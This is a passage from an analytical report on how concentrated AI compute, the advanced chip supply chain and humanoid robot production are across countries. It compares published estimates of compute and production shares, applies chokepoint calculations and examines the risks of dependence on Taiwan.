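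| Compute added since 2022 | US 72%, China about 10% | 0.53 to 0.56 | 1.8 to 1.9 |
| Humanoid robots | China about 85% | 0.72 to 0.75 | 1.3 to 1.4 |

A rule applied at factories in China could therefore cover most new humanoids, whereas no single government has as large a share of AI firms or compute. But the index doesn't show which country leads. If China and the United States swapped places in every row, the scores would stay the same, but an American official would have very different options.

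The rows also count different things, so they don't show that robotics is a more concentrated industry than AI. The first row includes every kind of AI firm worth over $500 million, so its HHI of 0.36 badly understates how concentrated frontier AI is. If that row covered only the five developers with the most compute, its HHI would be 1, because they are all American.

### Different ways of counting compute

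There are several published estimates of the American share of compute, all from Epoch AI, and they measure different things. Most use the H100-equivalent, which expresses the capacity of different AI chips as a number of Nvidia H100 chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, the conversion divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many as the H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit is imperfect because a chip with a high peak speed may still do some jobs badly, but a simple count of chips would be more misleading. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips but only about 10 per cent of the compute, because it relies more on weaker chips.

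| Method | Date | What it measures | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known clusters | May 2025 | Where large groups of AI chips stand | about 75% | 15% |
| Customs records | 2022 to 2026 | Where new chips ended up | 72% | about 10% |
| Chip ownership | End of 2025 | Which companies own the chips | 71% (five companies only) | No comparable figure |

To count clusters, Epoch AI compiled a list of AI supercomputers from announcements, news reports and satellite images. The list covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's cluster performance, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI*, a news brief. Economists at the Federal Reserve (2026) used the list but treated its Chinese figures as a lower bound, because little information about Chinese systems is public. The list also contains little information about users. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the paper behind it,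 notes that customers can rent many of the machines remotely.

The customs estimate is the better guide to where chips are because it does not depend on companies announcing what they have built. Factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, so most of them pass through customs on their way to a data centre. Epoch AI added the chips that China makes for itself. Smuggling makes the estimate less accurate, because a falsely declared chip is counted in the wrong country.

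The two methods disagree most about countries other than the United States and China. The cluster list gives these countries about 10 per cent of compute, while the customs estimate gives them 18 per cent. The cluster list covers well-known supercomputers and may miss many smaller data centres in Europe and Asia, which could explain the gap.

A measure of concentration depends on its date as much as its coverage. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of the year-end stock was less than a year old. According to 何, the United States acquired 78 per cent of new compute in the first half of 2026. That figure warrants some caution because the article wrongly affiliates Epoch AI with the University of Washington. If the figure is right, the American share of the total is still rising.

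The customs figure also raises Richardson and colleagues' estimate of the share of compute over which the American government could claim authority, from 76 per cent to about 85 per cent. With 72 per cent of compute in the United States instead of 54 per cent, their formula gives 0.72 + (0.28 × 0.48). The 0.48 is American companies' share of investment abroad, and it still dates from 2024.

Concentration can also be measured by who owns the compute rather than where it is. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The similarity to the 72 per cent from customs records is a coincidence. The ownership figure includes data centres that the five companies run abroad and leaves out other American owners, such as the cloud company CoreWeave.

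Epoch AI's ownership data also excludes smuggled chips, which could make a large difference to China's total. Epoch AI separately estimated that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 is roughly a third of China's compute and about 3 per cent of the world's.

The companies that own the chips do not necessarily use them. If OpenAI runs a model in a Microsoft data centre in Ireland, the compute is Irish by location, Microsoft's by ownership and OpenAI's by use. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, Anthropic probably more than 1 million, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Epoch AI based OpenAI's figure on the electrical capacity the company disclosed, and Anthropic's partly on a memo by OpenAI, its competitor. Together, these three companies and the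 laboratories at Google and Meta probably used less than half of the world's compute.

Chips can also change users faster than they can be moved. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic. The location and owner stayed the same, but a different laboratory was now running its models there. The count by user is therefore the most relevant for a risk such as loss of control during testing, even though it is the least certain.

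### A ranking that counted unbuilt data centres

*The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, a ranking by the data-centre services company TRG Datacenters, credits the United States with 39.7 million H100-equivalents and the United Arab Emirates with 23.1 million. China is seventh with 400,000. The ten countries in the ranking have about 79 million in total.

That is impossible, because even by July 2026 the world total was far below 79 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimated that all the AI compute sold worldwide by the end of 2025 came to about 20 million H100-equivalents, of which perhaps 16 million was running. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reported that more than 60 giant sites, some of them unfinished, had about 12 million H100-equivalents between them, or 27 per cent of the world's deployed compute, which implies a world total of around 44 million.

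TRG named Epoch AI's cluster list as its main source. The list includes unbuilt sites, and the totals for entries marked "planned" are very close to TRG's figures.

| Country | TRG's figure (millions) | Planned sites (millions) | Largest planned entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 39.7 | about 37.7 | A rumoured Meta campus, 20 |
| United Arab Emirates | 23.1 | about 23 | Abu Dhabi campus, 20, due in 2030 |
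| Saudi Arabia | 7.2 | about 7 | Neom campus, 5.1, due in 2031 |
| South Korea | 5.1 | 5.1 | One site, 5.1, due in 2028 |
| France | 2.4 | 2.4 | Fluidstack campus, 1.3, due in 2028 |

Planned sites therefore account for nearly all of the gap. Half of the American total comes from the Meta campus, which Epoch AI marked "unlikely", noting that the plans were still vague rumours. Without the planned sites, the United States would have about 2 million H100-equivalents on the list and South Korea almost none.

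The list includes some of the planned compute more than once. It has three entries for the Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, one for each phase of construction, and each later entry includes the chips from the earlier phases. Adding the three entries together would therefore count the first 100,000 chips three times.

China ranks low partly because it announces so little. A ranking that mixes planned clusters with existing ones moves countries up when they announce huge projects. The Federal Reserve's economists charted the two separately, and left China off the chart of planned clusters because they had too little information. TRG's figure for all of China is smaller than Epoch AI's middle estimate for smuggled chips alone.

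An analyst using a list like this should remove the planned sites, keep only the latest completed phase at each location, and check that the total does not exceed the number of chips sold worldwide.

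## Tracing the AI chip supply chain

Customs records and ownership data show where AI chips end up. Finding out which governments could interrupt or inspect the supply requires tracing a chip back through the companies that made it. The seller's annual report is a good place to start. According to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), Nvidia's filing for 2026 lists the factories that make its chips, its three memory suppliers and its assembly contractors.

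A company's list of suppliers usually covers only the firms it pays directly. Nvidia doesn't buy the machines that print its chips, so an analyst who looked only at its payments would miss ASML, the Dutch company that builds them. *Predicting the Financial Impact of Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites a global survey in which most companies understood the risks only among their direct suppliers. To find indirect suppliers, an analyst has to repeat the search for each supplier in turn, and can stop at a stage where buyers have plenty of alternatives.

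### From design to data centre

An AI accelerator is a chip that performs the huge number of simple calculations needed to train or run a model. Engineers in California design Nvidia's accelerators. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the processor, using ASML's machines to print the design onto a silicon wafer with extreme ultraviolet light. TSMC then mounts the processor beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory in a single package. The memory supplies data fast enough to keep the processor running. Contractors build the packages into servers for data centres.

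Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected most of the shares in the table. The figure for fabrication comes from Bloomberg Economics (2026).

| Stage | Leading firms and legal seats | Share | Why the stage clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator design | Nvidia (United States) | about 86% | Skilled designers |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% | Specialised suppliers, and a market too small for a rival |
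| Fabrication of advanced logic | TSMC (Taiwan) | 62% in Taiwan | Factory experience, and very costly plants |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | SK Hynix about 57% | Scale and factory experience |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | about 90% | Closeness to the chip factories |
| Server assembly | Hon Hai and Wistron (Taiwan) | No reliable figure | Nearby parts makers and large workforces |

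A rule aimed at Nvidia would cover less new compute than the design share implies, because Google designs its own accelerators with Broadcom, another American company. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts Broadcom's shipments of these accelerators at about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, with compute equal to 2 million H100s, twice that of the previous quarter.

Published estimates of Taiwan's share of chip fabrication differ widely. Akimitsu and the American think tank ITIF (2025) both put it at 92 per cent for the most advanced logic chips, which calculate rather than store data. But Akimitsu's figure comes from a 2021 study, while Bloomberg Economics used factory capacity in 2024, and the two may also define "advanced" differently. For AI accelerators, Akimitsu's older figure may be more accurate, since *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that TSMC makes almost all advanced logic.

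Memory looks less concentrated than packaging when measured by company. Akimitsu's HHI for memory is 0.42, which implies that Samsung and Micron each have a little over 21 per cent. Grouping companies by the country where they are legally based gives South Korea about 78 per cent and raises the HHI to roughly 0.66. This only approximates where the work happens, because Micron makes much of its memory in Taiwan and Japan.

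The first four stages are hard to copy for different reasons. A chip design is a file that can be sent anywhere, so design work stays in one place only because the people who can do it are there. ASML depends on suppliers such as the German optics company Zeiss, and it sells so few machines that a rival would struggle to recover the cost of developing its own. Fabrication takes hundreds of steps, and a factory with the same equipment as TSMC's can still produce far more faulty chips. Geopolitical Monitor attributes Taiwan's lead to specialised workers, links with suppliers and tacit knowledge, which match Marshall's three causes. MacroPolo's *AI Chips Key Takeaways* adds the enormous cost of building a plant.

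Packaging used to be a cheap final step. Now a single bad joint can ruin a processor and several stacks of expensive memory, so it helps if the engineers who made the chip are close by. Server assembly is easier to move. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) notes that some of it happens in countries near the data centres, such as Mexico. Taiwan still does a great deal of it, though. Chatterjee (2026), in *Is Taiwan’s AI engine on fire?*, reports that data-processing machines made up about $190 billion, or 33.5 per cent, of Taiwan's $574.3 billion of exports in the first eight months of 2026.

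### A test for a chokepoint

A chokepoint is a stage of a supply chain with so few suppliers that losing or restricting them stops the later stages. A high market share alone does not prove that a stage is one. Buyers may be able to find a substitute quickly, or live off their stocks until one is ready. A rough test combines all of these:

months of output lost = (s × T) − S

Here s is the share of world supply that stops, T is the months needed to build a substitute, and S is the stock on hand, measured in months of normal world use. The formula assumes the substitute arrives all at once. In the table, only the shares for packaging and gallium are real figures, and the rest are illustrative.

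| What stops | s | T | S | Months of world output lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced packaging by TSMC | 0.90 | 24 | 1 | 20.6 |
| Half of server assembly | 0.50 | 6 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Gallium production in China | 0.99 | 24 | 12 | 11.8 |

Chipmakers need small amounts of the metal gallium. China, which produces nearly all of it, began requiring export licences in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024. Akimitsu points out that price is a poor guide to this sort of dependence. If gallium makes up 0.1 per cent of a chip's cost, doubling its price raises the chip's cost by only 0.1 per cent, but a factory that can't get any gallium can't make the chip. *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that slightly more than 5 per cent of American chipmakers' equipment and materials come from China. That small share is also a poor guide to dependence,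 because it could include things nobody else sells.

Cheap materials that keep well are easy to stockpile. The American Enterprise Institute's *No Gas, No Chips* (2026) recommends mineral reserves and backup suppliers that factories have tested in advance. Accelerators are much less practical to stockpile, because each costs tens of thousands of dollars and newer models soon outperform it. Buyers also have few to spare. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, says American AI companies cannot get enough chips, even though five of the largest buyers planned to spend almost $700 billion on capital projects in 2026.

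### What still depends on Taiwan

Taiwan's chip fabrication and packaging meet the test. One company dominates both, and the Council on Foreign Relations expects that replacing lost Taiwanese capacity would take years. Bloomberg Economics estimates that a blockade would exhaust the world's chip inventories within weeks. Server assembly meets the test less clearly because contractors already have factories in other countries.

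Even without a war, an earthquake or energy shortage could interrupt Taiwan's chip production. The island lies in an earthquake zone and imports most of its energy. Chmura, an American economics consultancy, warned in 2026 of looming shortages of energy and of helium, a gas that chip factories use. Maremonti, in *Stress-Testing EU-Taiwan Semiconductor Supply Chains*, counts the Strait of Hormuz, a route for Gulf oil and gas, among the chokepoints that threaten both Taiwan's chip industry and Europe's.

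TSMC's plants in Arizona reduce this dependence. According to ITIF, the United States had no capacity to make the most complex logic chips in 2022. TSMC began large-scale production near Phoenix in late 2024, and a year later it was making wafers there for Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators. American officials can now inspect a stage of production that they could not inspect before, and an earthquake in Taiwan would not stop the wafer production in Arizona.

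A wafer made in Arizona must be cut into chips and packaged with memory before it is of much use, and factories in Taiwan still package nearly all advanced AI chips. TSMC and the American company Amkor have announced packaging plants in Arizona. *How to Catch a GPU* found no current alternative to TSMC's packaging at a comparable scale or success rate.

If production in Taiwan stopped, the stage with the least remaining capacity would limit how many accelerators the world could make. According to Bloomberg Economics, 38 per cent of advanced logic capacity is outside Taiwan, but only about 10 per cent of advanced packaging capacity belongs to companies other than TSMC. If TSMC did all of its packaging in Taiwan, the world could finish at most about a tenth of its normal output of accelerators, even if Arizona doubled its wafer output. The 38 per cent figure also overstates how much logic capacity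 could readily replace Taiwan's, because much of it belongs to companies such as Samsung and Intel, and engineers would have to rework a chip's design before another company's factory could make it.

If Taiwan stopped producing chips, those already in data centres would keep running. Eric Breckenfeld of the Semiconductor Industry Association predicted, on the podcast behind ChinaTalk's *What Happens Without Taiwan's Chips?*, that Google and Amazon would stop building new servers. According to Epoch AI's figures, the world's computing capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, a year without new chips would leave capacity at less than 40 per cent of what it would otherwise have been. A halt in Taiwan would therefore greatly slow the next generation of models, but it would not reduce the dangers of existing ones.

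### How much the United States and China would lose

Daniel Carey's *China is more exposed to semiconductor supply-chain disruptions than the US* (Epoch AI, October 2026) estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. Carey traced chips through input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. He then modelled a shock to Taiwan's supply and a decoupling, in which rival economies cut their trade ties.

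The tables matter because most buyers of chips never see one. Suppose a dollar's worth of cars contains 1 cent of chips that the carmaker bought directly and 10 cents of electronics. If chips account for 20 cents in each dollar of electronics, the total is:

1 + (0.10 × 20) = 3 cents

The carmaker's own purchases show only a third of this. Economists do the same sum for whole economies by putting the cents per dollar into a matrix, A, and calculating A + A² + A³ and so on. The first term covers an industry's own purchases, the second its suppliers' purchases, and each later term goes one step further back. Using data of this kind, Baldwin, Freeman and Theodorakopoulos (2023) found in *Hidden Exposure* that American dependence on foreign suppliers, especially Chinese ones, is much larger than ordinary trade data suggest.

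China's higher exposure is plausible because it makes so many of the world's electronics. Haramboure, Lalanne and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerabilities in the semiconductor supply chain*, found that Asian economies depend on foreign chips mainly for electronics, while the United States and Europe depend on them more for vehicles and machinery. China also needs customers abroad. Hsiao (2026), in *Why US midterm sweep could cost China's AI exports*, reports Bloomberg Economics' view that China's boom in hardware exports depends on the construction of American data centres.

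The ratio of 2.7 shares some weaknesses with any estimate from input-output tables. The tables assume that industries use inputs in fixed proportions, so they don't account for stockpiles or substitutes. They also measure chips in dollars, so a cheap chip counts for very little even if a car factory can't run without it. The ratio also doesn't show how large the losses are, since losses of 2.7 and 1 per cent would produce the same ratio as losses of 27 and 10 per cent.

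A more serious problem for frontier AI is that standard input-output tables treat a server as an investment, like a building, rather than an input to what the data centre sells. The links between industries therefore leave out most of an AI laboratory's dependence on new accelerators. American laboratories might suffer more than Chinese ones even if China's economy lost more overall. Most new compute goes to the United States, and Chmura found that 94 per cent of American imports of graphics processors, the type of chip Nvidia sells, came from Taiwan as of January 2026. Chinese developers already have to manage with fewer of these chips, partly by using Huawei's.

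Bloomberg Economics built a broader model for its February 2026 report. The model first removes Taiwan's factories, which have 62 per cent of the world's capacity for cutting-edge logic chips and 31 per cent for less advanced ones. In the war scenario, China also halts its own chip exports. The model cuts the output of chip-using industries in line with the shortage, then uses input-output tables to estimate the effect on their suppliers. It also adds the effects of lost trade between the United States and China, closed ports and a financial panic. If an industry is hit by both the chip shortage and the loss of trade, the model counts only the larger effect.

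Bloomberg Economics estimates that a US-China war over Taiwan would cost the world about $10.6 trillion in the first year, or 9.6 per cent of global output. South Korea would lose 23 per cent of its output, a far greater share than either the United States or China. The estimate assumes that the war would last a year, to keep the scenarios comparable, though Bloomberg considered a war of a few months plausible. Stockpiles could make the global loss smaller, but it would exceed 15 per cent if every production line that needs chips stopped completely. The estimate leaves out Chinese bans on exporting minerals and magnets. Rhodium Group, a research firm, warns that crucial data on the chip supply chain are not public, which limits any model of this kind.

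An older industry study provides another comparison. Finviz, citing The New York Times, reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association commissioned it in 2022.

| Estimate | China's loss of output | US loss of output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, supply shocks | | | 2.7 |
| Bloomberg Economics, blockade | 8.9% | 3.2% | 2.8 |
| Bloomberg Economics, war | 11% | 6.6% | 1.7 |
| Industry study, blockade | 16% | 11% | 1.5 |

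Epoch AI's ratio closely matches the blockade scenario, but this only mildly supports either, because both rely on input-output tables. The gap narrows in Bloomberg Economics' war scenario partly because China keeps its own chips at home. Chinese factories face a 30 per cent shortfall, while production of advanced electronics in the rest of the world falls by 75 per cent.

China loses more in all four comparisons, but an earlier exercise at RAND, an American research institute, suggested that China might have the advantage. In *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability*, Martin, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) asked US government officials and people from chip-using industries to act out their responses to a Chinese attempt to unify with Taiwan. The American side never gained an advantage, whether unification was peaceful or contested. The players found no good short-term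 options, and supporting Taiwanese resistance risked economic turmoil that American voters would not tolerate for long.

The two kinds of result can both be right, since the country that loses more output might still be more willing to bear the loss. A role-playing exercise can show how a government might reason under pressure, but not how large the losses would be. Most of the players also began with little idea of how long replacing Taiwan's factories would take or what it would cost. Better-informed officials might have chosen differently, though real officials might know no more than the players did.

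### Would moving production make a war more likely?

Martin and colleagues recommended immediately starting to move some chip production out of Taiwan. They argued that the side better able to withstand a disruption has the advantage, so China would find it harder to intimidate a more resilient United States. The Hoover Institution's *Silicon Triangle* likewise presents making some chips at home as insurance. New factories outside Taiwan would also help after an earthquake or a power failure, when deterrence is irrelevant.

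Opponents of new factories worry about weakening Taiwan's "silicon shield", the protection from attack that its chip industry is thought to provide. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* does not oppose new factories, but it treats American dependence on Taiwan as useful to Washington and recommends that U.S. officials cite it when they argue for stability, both at home and in Beijing.

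The shield could work by making an attack damaging to China or by giving the United States a reason to defend Taiwan. Moving production to Arizona threatens the second effect more than the first. China would still lose Taiwan's chips in a war, and it could hardly expect to buy replacements from Arizona while fighting the United States. But Bloomberg Economics notes that Donald Trump has questioned the logic of defending Taiwan, and a president with that view might find it easier to stay out if American companies no longer needed its chips.

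The disagreement is therefore largely about whether dependence makes the United States more willing to fight for Taiwan or more afraid to. The RAND exercise is some evidence that it makes the country more afraid, but a single exercise can't settle the question. It is also unclear whether chips would determine what China does. According to Bloomberg Economics, China's leaders care about unification because the Communist Party has tied its legitimacy to it, and they hold back mainly because an invasion might fail.

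Relocating chip factories could weaken deterrence and so make war more likely. The expected loss is p × L, where p is the chance of a war and L is the damage to output if one happens. If new factories reduced L by a quarter, the expected loss would still fall unless p rose by more than a third, for example from a hypothetical 2 per cent a year to more than 2.67 per cent. Nobody has measured how p responds to the location of chip factories. Because L leaves out the people a war would kill, a much smaller rise in p could make the move a mistake.

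## Tracing the humanoid robot supply chain

TSMC dominates the production of advanced AI chips, but no single company dominates the humanoid robot supply chain. Makers of humanoids buy many kinds of parts from China, Japan, Europe, South Korea and the United States. An analyst can begin with the bill of materials, which lists each part and its cost, and then find out which countries make the parts that are hardest to replace.

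McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* puts the parts for one humanoid at roughly $30,000 to $150,000. Actuators, which move the joints, account for 40 to 60 per cent of that cost. Sensors make up 10 to 20 per cent, computers and control electronics 10 to 15 per cent, and the frame and battery 5 to 10 per cent each. MERICS, a German think tank that studies China, reports in *Embodied AI* that the Chinese company Unitree sells its small G1 humanoid for about €11,650. That is less than half of McKinsey's lowest figure for parts alone, so the cheapest robots must fall outside McKinsey's range.

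### The parts of the body

The motors in a humanoid's actuators contain permanent magnets. In rotating joints, the motor is attached to a set of gears called a reducer. Joints that push and pull use a screw instead. Ball screws run on balls, while planetary roller screws use threaded rollers, which can carry heavier loads. An encoder measures the joint's position, and a driver board controls the motor's current.

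The table's figures for magnets, bearings, encoders and driver boards are shares of production capacity from McKinsey's *China’s humanoid robot edge*. The gear and assembly figures come from humanoid.guide (2026), a trade publication, and the ball screw figure comes from MERICS. Strain-wave gears, or harmonic drives, are the light reducers in many humanoid joints, and RV gears are a heavier type of reducer.

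| Part | Chinese share | Other suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent magnets | 90% | Japan 3%, United States 3% |
| Assembly of actuator modules | 55% | No breakdown |
| Strain-wave gears | 42% | Harmonic Drive Systems (Japan) 50% |
| Bearings | 40% | Japan 25%, Germany 20% |
| Encoders | 40% | Japan 30%, Germany 15% |
| Driver boards | 30% | Japan 20%, South Korea 15% |
| RV gears | No figure | Nabtesco (Japan) 65% |
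| Special ball screws | At most 10% | Schaeffler (Germany), THK and NSK (Japan) 90% together |

China could delay motor production in other countries by withholding magnets, and Germany and Japan could do the same to Chinese robot production by withholding precision screws. Elon Musk has said that magnet shortages affected production of Optimus, Tesla's humanoid. The screw figure is rougher than the magnet figure, because MERICS took it from an article by a Chinese fund manager. McKinsey also expects shortages of planetary roller screws, which only a few specialists such as Sweden's SKF can make.

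The chokepoint test used for chips also works here. Suppose that replacing China's magnet factories would take 36 months and that robot makers held three months of stock. Losing 90 per cent of supply would then cost (0.90 × 36) − 3 = 29.4 months of world output. With the same delay and stock, losing Japan's half of the strain-wave gears would cost 15 months, because Chinese factories could carry on. (The delays and stocks are invented.)

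American companies make few of these parts. Morgan Stanley's *Humanoids* found few American alternatives for screws, reducers, motors and batteries. SemiAnalysis' *America Is Missing The New Labor Economy* estimates that building a common type of robot arm costs about 2.2 times as much in the United States as in China, and that even parts labelled "Made in USA" rely heavily on Chinese materials.

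The United States does better in sensors and hands. The American company ATI Industrial Automation is one of the few makers of the sensors that measure force at a robot's wrist. Output is hard to raise quickly because each sensor needs careful calibration. Hands are the most intricate part of the body. The latest version of Optimus has 50 actuators in its hands and 28 in its other joints. A Chinese industry ranking quoted by MERICS gives American firms an A for hands and computing but a C for motors, reducers, screws and sensors. In those four categories, Japan gets an A and China and Europe get a B. Batteries are easier to find, because CATL in China, Panasonic in Japan, and LG and Samsung in South Korea already make them in huge numbers for electric cars.

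MERICS also says that China controls 63 per cent of the key companies in the supply chain for humanoid components. That figure comes from the Humanoid 100, a list of companies that Morgan Stanley published in February 2025, so it measures the number of firms, not their output. Other sources give different figures for the same list. Robotics & Automation News (2025) reports that 56 per cent of the companies are in China, and CIW's *China Holds 63% of Global Humanoid Robot Supply Chain* gives 45 per cent for makers of body parts. Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *SZ robotics firm makes Morgan Stanley’s ‘Humanoid 100’ list* (2025) counts only 37 Chinese companies. The percentages probably refer to different groups within the list. Market shares for each part are a better guide to who could interrupt production, since the list gives a small gear maker the same weight as BYD, a large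 carmaker.

### The onboard computer and the control model

Chinese robot makers depend most on the United States for computing. Nvidia sells onboard computers called Jetson, and its Isaac software lets simulated robots practise movements before real ones perform them. MERICS found that most major Chinese makers use Nvidia's products in some way. Unitree, AgiBot, UBTech, Galbot and EngineAI were among the first companies to receive Nvidia's Jetson Thor computer.

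Simulators matter because training data for robots is scarce. Language model developers could collect text from the internet, but nobody had a comparable store of recordings that pair robots' sensor readings with their movements. Data from one robot may also be of little use for training another with different joints. Unitree therefore uses Nvidia's simulator to train its robots in complex movements, and Galbot used it to create a large set of simulated hand grasps. AgiBot has built facilities where real robots generate data by practising tasks, and large centres in Beijing, Shanghai and Hefei coordinate data for start-ups.

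Developers use this data to train the control model. Many now favour vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction into movements. Google DeepMind introduced the approach with RT-2, and MERICS still considers American research ahead. Galbot has separate models for grasping, navigation and shop work, which MERICS takes as a sign that a single model for everything is hard to build.

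A robot can depend on American technology that doesn't appear in its parts list. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) report that the Unitree G1 they examined had a main chip from the Chinese company Rockchip and depth cameras from the American company Intel, although SemiAnalysis calls the G1 "entirely decoupled from American components". Even without the Intel cameras, some of the G1's movements would still have been developed in Nvidia's simulator.

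Nvidia also relies on Chinese hardware. ABC News' *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026) reports that in June Nvidia revealed a reference design, a template for other developers, that uses a Unitree body. In July the United States banned imports of new foreign-made humanoids.

Jetson Thor uses Nvidia's Blackwell design, which TSMC manufactures, so a halt in Taiwanese production would delay new robots as well as new data centres. Robot makers have some alternatives. Tesla adapted the computer from its cars, Qualcomm sells a processor for humanoids, and the G1, a simple robot, runs on a cheaper Chinese chip.

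### The Yangtze River Delta and Shenzhen

China's best-known robot clusters are in the Yangtze River Delta, around Shanghai, and in Shenzhen, about 1,000 kilometres to the south-west. AgiBot is in Shanghai and Unitree in nearby Hangzhou, while UBTech and EngineAI are in Shenzhen. Most of the published figures come from Chinese state media, which have a reason to present both clusters favourably. The table draws on *Zhangjiang* (Tang, Wang and Shen, 2026), a state newspaper article about a town in Shanghai, and *Shenzhen's Robot Valley emerges as global hub of robotics innovation*, from a state news site in Guangdong.

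| State media figures | Zhangjiang, Shanghai | Robot Valley, Shenzhen |
|---|---|---|
| Area | One town, with a wider cluster within 150 km | A 10 km stretch |
| Firms | More than 130, nearly 80 of them in humanoids | More than 200 in robotics |
| Speed | A prototype in two weeks, down from one to two months | A new circuit board in one to two weeks |

*The Yangtze River Delta* (2026), from CGTN, another state outlet, credits the delta with over 45 per cent of China's robotics industry. The delta produces about a quarter of China's economic output, so its location quotient is roughly 1.8. A region that large could not score above 4 even if it had the whole industry, so the threshold of 5 suggested earlier for a humanoid cluster suits a smaller area such as Zhangjiang. Zhangjiang has nearly 80 humanoid firms, which probably include the ten makers of robots or joints that the definition requires,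 but it would qualify only if its robot makers also buy at least half of their joints locally.

Shared suppliers are the best supported of Marshall's three causes. A company that builds one prototype after another could make 26 a year at two weeks each, but only 6 to 12 at one to two months each. SemiAnalysis, which is not a state outlet, gives a similar account of drones. DJI could get almost any part from a Shenzhen factory within hours, while its American competitor GoPro designed drones in California, had them made in Asia and waited several weeks for each new version. GoPro's drone sometimes lost power in flight, and the company gave up on the product. Slow prototyping left GoPro less time to find such faults, though it may not have been the only reason the company gave up.

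Electric-car suppliers give both clusters a head start because cars and humanoids use similar motors, magnets, bearings, power electronics and batteries. The carmaker GAC powers its GoMate robot with batteries derived from those in its cars, and XPeng's Iron robot navigates with sensors and software developed for self-driving. But TrendForce's *Development of China's Humanoid Robot Industry* warns that shrinking parts to fit a humanoid is much harder than making them to car standards, and McKinsey found that force and touch sensors benefit little from the car industry.

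There is less evidence for a shared pool of labour. Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, worked briefly at DJI in Shenzhen before he started his company in Hangzhou, so he may have brought some know-how with him, as Marshall's English mechanics did. Figures on how often engineers change employers within each cluster would be a better test.

Most of the evidence that know-how spreads between neighbours is promotional. Tang and colleagues describe engineers solving problems in shared pantries, and a Shenzhen university president says that a professor can have a paper in the morning and a nearby factory can test it by the afternoon.

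Government planning also explains some of the clustering. Shanghai's 2025 plan named Zhangjiang as the industry's main site, much as the kings in Marshall's account chose where foreign weavers would settle. If firms stay after the subsidies end, that will be better evidence that they benefit from being near each other.

### How many humanoids China makes

According to MERICS, China produced 12,800 humanoids in 2025, about 90 per cent of the world total. Fortune (2026) cites an estimate of 85 per cent by the bank Barclays. The difference could come from the world total used, since 12,800 robots are 90 per cent of about 14,200 and 85 per cent of about 15,000. ABC News cites a figure of 15,000 shipped worldwide from the research firm Omdia.

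Omdia's count has changed. In January, TechNode (2026) reported Omdia's estimate of about 13,000 shipments worldwide, which would put China's share at 98 per cent. The figures also mix robots produced with robots shipped, so "85 to 90 per cent" is about as precise as an analyst can be for 2025. The figure of 343,400 humanoids made in Shenzhen that year, from the article on the city's Robot Valley, is too unreliable to use. It is 27 times MERICS's figure for all of China and probably includes other kinds of robot.

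Estimates for the first half of 2026 vary more. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) collected three, and *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) reported another from the research firm IDC.

| Source of the count | Robots, first half of 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | World shipments |
| Counterpoint Research | over 22,000 | World shipments |
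| IDC | nearly 25,000 | World shipments |
| A Chinese industry alliance | over 30,000 | Shipments by Chinese makers only |

News reports also cite two different IDC figures for China's share of humanoid robot shipments. Koetsier gives 95 per cent, while TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) gives 77.9 per cent, or just over 19,000 robots. The higher figure may count every robot by a Chinese maker, and the lower one only those delivered within China. If so, Chinese makers sent between 4,000 and 5,000 robots abroad in six months. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) supports the higher figure. At 95 per cent, the HHI for humanoids would be about 0.90, compared with 0.72 at 85 per cent.

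China's industry ministry has forecast that the country will make more than 100,000 humanoids in 2026. *China expects humanoid robot production to exceed 100,000 units this year* (高, 2026), a state media report, adds that production had passed 40,000 by the end of June. That figure fits the other counts fairly well if it includes earlier years, since subtracting the 12,800 from 2025 leaves about 27,000, but it is far above all of them if it covers only six months.

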